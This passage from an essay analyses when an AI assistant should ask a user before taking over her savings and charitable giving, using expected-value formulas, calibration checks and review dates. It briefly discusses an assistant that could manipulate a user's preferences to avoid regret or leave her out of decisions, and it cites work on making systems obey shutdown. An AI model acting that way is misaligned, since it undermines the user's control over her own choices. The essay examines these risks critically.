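| Wrong 25% of the time | 1 | 4.75 |
| Yes, whatever she would conclude | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong 5% of the time, after a longer conversation | 2 | 6.35 |

If she would answer a quick question wrongly more than about 23% of the time, asking it is worse than not asking. "Are you sure?" at the end of a night shift probably belongs in the fourth row, because she has just asked for the handover and would confirm it. The assistant would annoy her and learn nothing. A conversation that gets her to think is worth more, even at twice the burden, provided the assistant doesn't steer her.

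The formula also counts Ruth's answer only as evidence, but it is her decision too, as it would be for a patient who has capacity. So an error rate of 25% doesn't entitle the assistant to leave her out of a decision about her own money, though it is a reason to wait until she has slept.

### Checking the estimate

A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, events it assigns a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Nobody can check this for idealized verdicts, because Ruth never gives one. p may not even be a single number, since it might be 95% if Ruth spent a month reading and 70% if she spent a month talking to her sister.

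The assistant could settle for predicting what Ruth will say after a free weekend. Even then, it would take many weekends to tell whether its predictions are right 98% of the time or only 90%. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 39% chance of making at most one mistake in 20 predictions, so a nearly perfect record of that length is weak evidence of 98% accuracy. Over 50 predictions, the chance falls to about 3%. Ruth won't make 50 permanent handovers, so most of the record would have to come from other decisions or other people.

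Letting the assistant think for longer may not help. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, gave language models ambiguous questions from simulated users. When the models reasoned for longer, they asked very few clarifying questions, and their answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether they had understood the request.

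The simplest of several partial checks is for the assistant to record its prediction before it asks, so that it can't adjust the prediction to fit her answer. But if it asks only when it is unsure, the record will leave out the confident predictions it acted on without asking, which are the ones where overconfidence causes harm.

Asking in a random sample of the confident cases fixes this with little loss. If p really is 0.98, each unnecessary question loses 0.2, so asking in one case out of ten loses an average of 0.02 per decision. Undetected overconfidence of the kind described earlier loses 3. The sample still records what Ruth says rather than what she would conclude under better conditions, and it doesn't help with a decision she makes only once. Ruth also has to accept a few questions after asking for none.

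The assistant could run several predictors with different assumptions, such as one that weights Ruth's recent messages more heavily and another that favors her past donations. Comparing them doesn't require knowing what she would actually decide. If they disagree about whether she would endorse the handover, the answer depends on an assumption that Ruth should see. Agreement is less informative, since models from different companies often share a default stance.

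Later regret is evidence from someone who has lived with the result. But Ruth can regret only what she notices, and she may blame a good decision for bad luck. If the assistant wrongly refuses a handover, she will also never learn what she missed. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system partly by whether the person endorses what happened, given the preferences they hold at a chosen later date. They also want a limit on how far and how fast the system may change those preferences. Without one, an assistant could avoid regret by gradually changing Ruth's preferences until she no longer minded the result.

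Since all these checks can miss a bad estimate, some protection shouldn't depend on the estimate. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argues that designers should allow for errors in the first version of a system. The off-switch result relies on the machine having the right beliefs about what people might value. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey wants systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. For Ruth, this could mean that her bank blocks any transfer she can't reverse until she confirms it, even if the assistant is wrongly certain of her wishes.

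### When a prediction might be enough

Prediction is easiest to justify when the person can't be reached and the decision can't wait. If a savings offer expires at midnight and Ruth's phone is off until morning, the assistant has to guess. Her choice of charities can wait until tomorrow, so her being out of reach tonight is no reason to predict it. Telling the assistant to stop asking doesn't make her unreachable.

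The assistant also needs less certainty when a choice is small or reversible. In one of the experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, users could correct an answer after receiving it, and the researchers' method asked fewer questions because acting and being corrected was often as informative as asking. This works only if the user notices the mistake. Suppose Ruth loses 4 from an unwanted change if she catches it and 40 if she doesn't. If she catches half of them, the average loss is 22, and the assistant should ask unless p is above about 0.955. Small choices can also add up. A hundred gifts of $50 would use up her whole $5,000 for the year, and she can't get any of them back.

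The assistant may have a good record on similar predictions, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. A good record of predicting her choices about savings accounts is little evidence that it can predict her choices about charities. The record also goes out of date if she leaves medicine, and the assistant may not know that she has changed until its predictions start to fail.

Ruth could knowingly agree to be predicted, as a patient can in an advance directive, but she would need to know roughly how often the assistant is wrong, which decisions the agreement covers, and how to withdraw. A message she sent when she was tired at the end of a shift doesn't show that she knows any of this. The assistant also can't supply her consent by predicting that she would give it, because that would be using prediction to authorize prediction. Even well-informed consent may not cover something she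 never imagined, such as the shelter merging with an organization she dislikes.

Finally, the assistant could disclose each prediction and give her time to veto it. A notice such as "I expect you would want to move the $3,000 bonus to savings, and I'll do it on Thursday unless you object" takes a few seconds to read. But she probably wouldn't read sixty of them a month, and the assistant could then learn nothing about her wishes from her silence. Disclosing a prediction can also influence the answer, as it may have done in the CPR study.

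Each of these conditions makes up for some weaknesses of the others. For instance, Ruth can reverse only the changes she hears about, so reversibility protects her much more when the assistant tells her what it changed. The midnight savings offer meets most of the conditions if she can withdraw the money later and the assistant tells her in the morning. The permanent handover of her giving meets hardly any. She is reachable, she couldn't recover the donations, the assistant has never predicted a decision like it, and disclosure would stop just when she needed it. The remaining condition is her consent, which the assistant can establish only by asking her.

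### How one handover leads to the next

The calculation so far treats each decision separately, but over several years the decisions affect one another. If the assistant predicts that Ruth would endorse handing over her regular donations, she stops choosing them. When the shelter closes two years later, the assistant's best evidence about her giving is two years old. She has also had less practice at comparing charities, so her answers may be less reliable when it does ask.

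As a person's answers become less reliable, the next handover becomes easier to justify. At p = 0.90, acting without Ruth is worth 5. Asking her is worth 6.7 if she is wrong 10% of the time but only 4.75 if she is wrong 25% of the time, at which point, by this calculation, the assistant should leave her out. The assistant may still estimate p at 0.90 because nobody has been checking. Each step may look reasonable. We don't know how quickly this would happen, because it depends on how fast people's judgment declines without practice and how fast their values change.

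Part of the solution is to count what an answer is worth for later decisions. Call this v. Asking is then better than acting when

(1 − p)L + v > c

At p = 0.98, (1 − p)L is 0.8, so asking is better if v is above 0.2. If her answer improved ten later decisions by 0.03 each, v would be 0.3. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't count this benefit. The formula still omits any value Ruth may get from staying involved.

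But there is a good case that handing over routine decisions gives people more room to reflect on what matters to them. People have always delegated, and someone whose partner does the taxes hasn't obviously lost control of their life. Ruth's attention is limited, and if she spends an evening on interest rates, she can't use it to decide whether to leave medicine. In the model by Wang and colleagues, agents that find answers themselves leave the person free for the questions only the person can answer. Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better service, either. In a simulated cooking task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56–59% of a user's preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked.

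This argument seems right about Ruth's savings, where she mostly wants a good rate and access to her money. It is less persuasive about her giving, which may be something that matters to her. The argument also assumes that people use the time they save to reflect. Ruth might use it to sleep, which would be a good reason to delegate but wouldn't keep her in practice at reflecting. Researchers could test the argument by randomly assigning people to delegate routine decisions or keep making them, then comparing how carefully they handle a major decision a year later.

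### Handing over in stages or setting a review date

Ruth has options between a permanent handover and none. Kanwal and Tran argue that the less certain a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should keep that person's future options open. The assistant could keep Ruth's options open by taking over in stages or by setting a date for her to reconsider.

In a staged handover, the assistant might manage the savings now, start choosing gifts under $100 in the spring, and take on the rest in the autumn if its predictions have been accurate. Mistakes come early, when they do less harm, and Ruth keeps practicing on the decisions she hasn't handed over. But she has to answer questions for most of a year, which she wanted to avoid. Success at one stage is also limited evidence of success at the next, because the hardest decisions come last.

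With a review date, the assistant takes over everything at once and asks her in March whether to continue. She gets relief immediately, and by March she has finished her night shifts and knows what the arrangement is like. If ending it then limits the loss to 4, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 7.6 at p = 0.90. Asking tonight is worth much less, 5.4, if tonight's answer would be wrong 20% of the time. But if she renews out of habit, the loss is the full 40 and the plan is worth only 4. Living with the arrangement may also have made her like it.

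It matters a great deal what happens if she doesn't reply in March. If the arrangement continues, one missed message could make the trial permanent, but if it lapses, she gets her decisions back when she may be too busy to make them. Continuing is reasonable for the savings, since she can take back control whenever she likes. The assistant could pause new donations and keep up only the regular ones she chose herself.

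Handing over in stages therefore suits decisions that are hard to undo, and a review date suits those Ruth can easily reverse. The assistant could take over her savings tonight, promise not to mention them until March, and leave her giving unchanged until she has had a few days' rest. It should tell her what it is doing and why. Then it could ask her one question about her giving and include the facts she needs to answer it.

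That question should separate Ruth's request that the assistant stop asking from her request that the arrangement be permanent. Most of the benefit probably comes from being left alone, and most of the possible loss from being unable to take the decisions back. If the assistant stopped sending questions but let her take decisions back whenever she liked, she would get nearly all of G and avoid much of L.

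Some people do have a reason to bind themselves. If Ruth knows that she panics and withdraws her savings whenever markets fall, she may want to be unable to change her mind. She could ask for a one-year lock and decide again when it ends.
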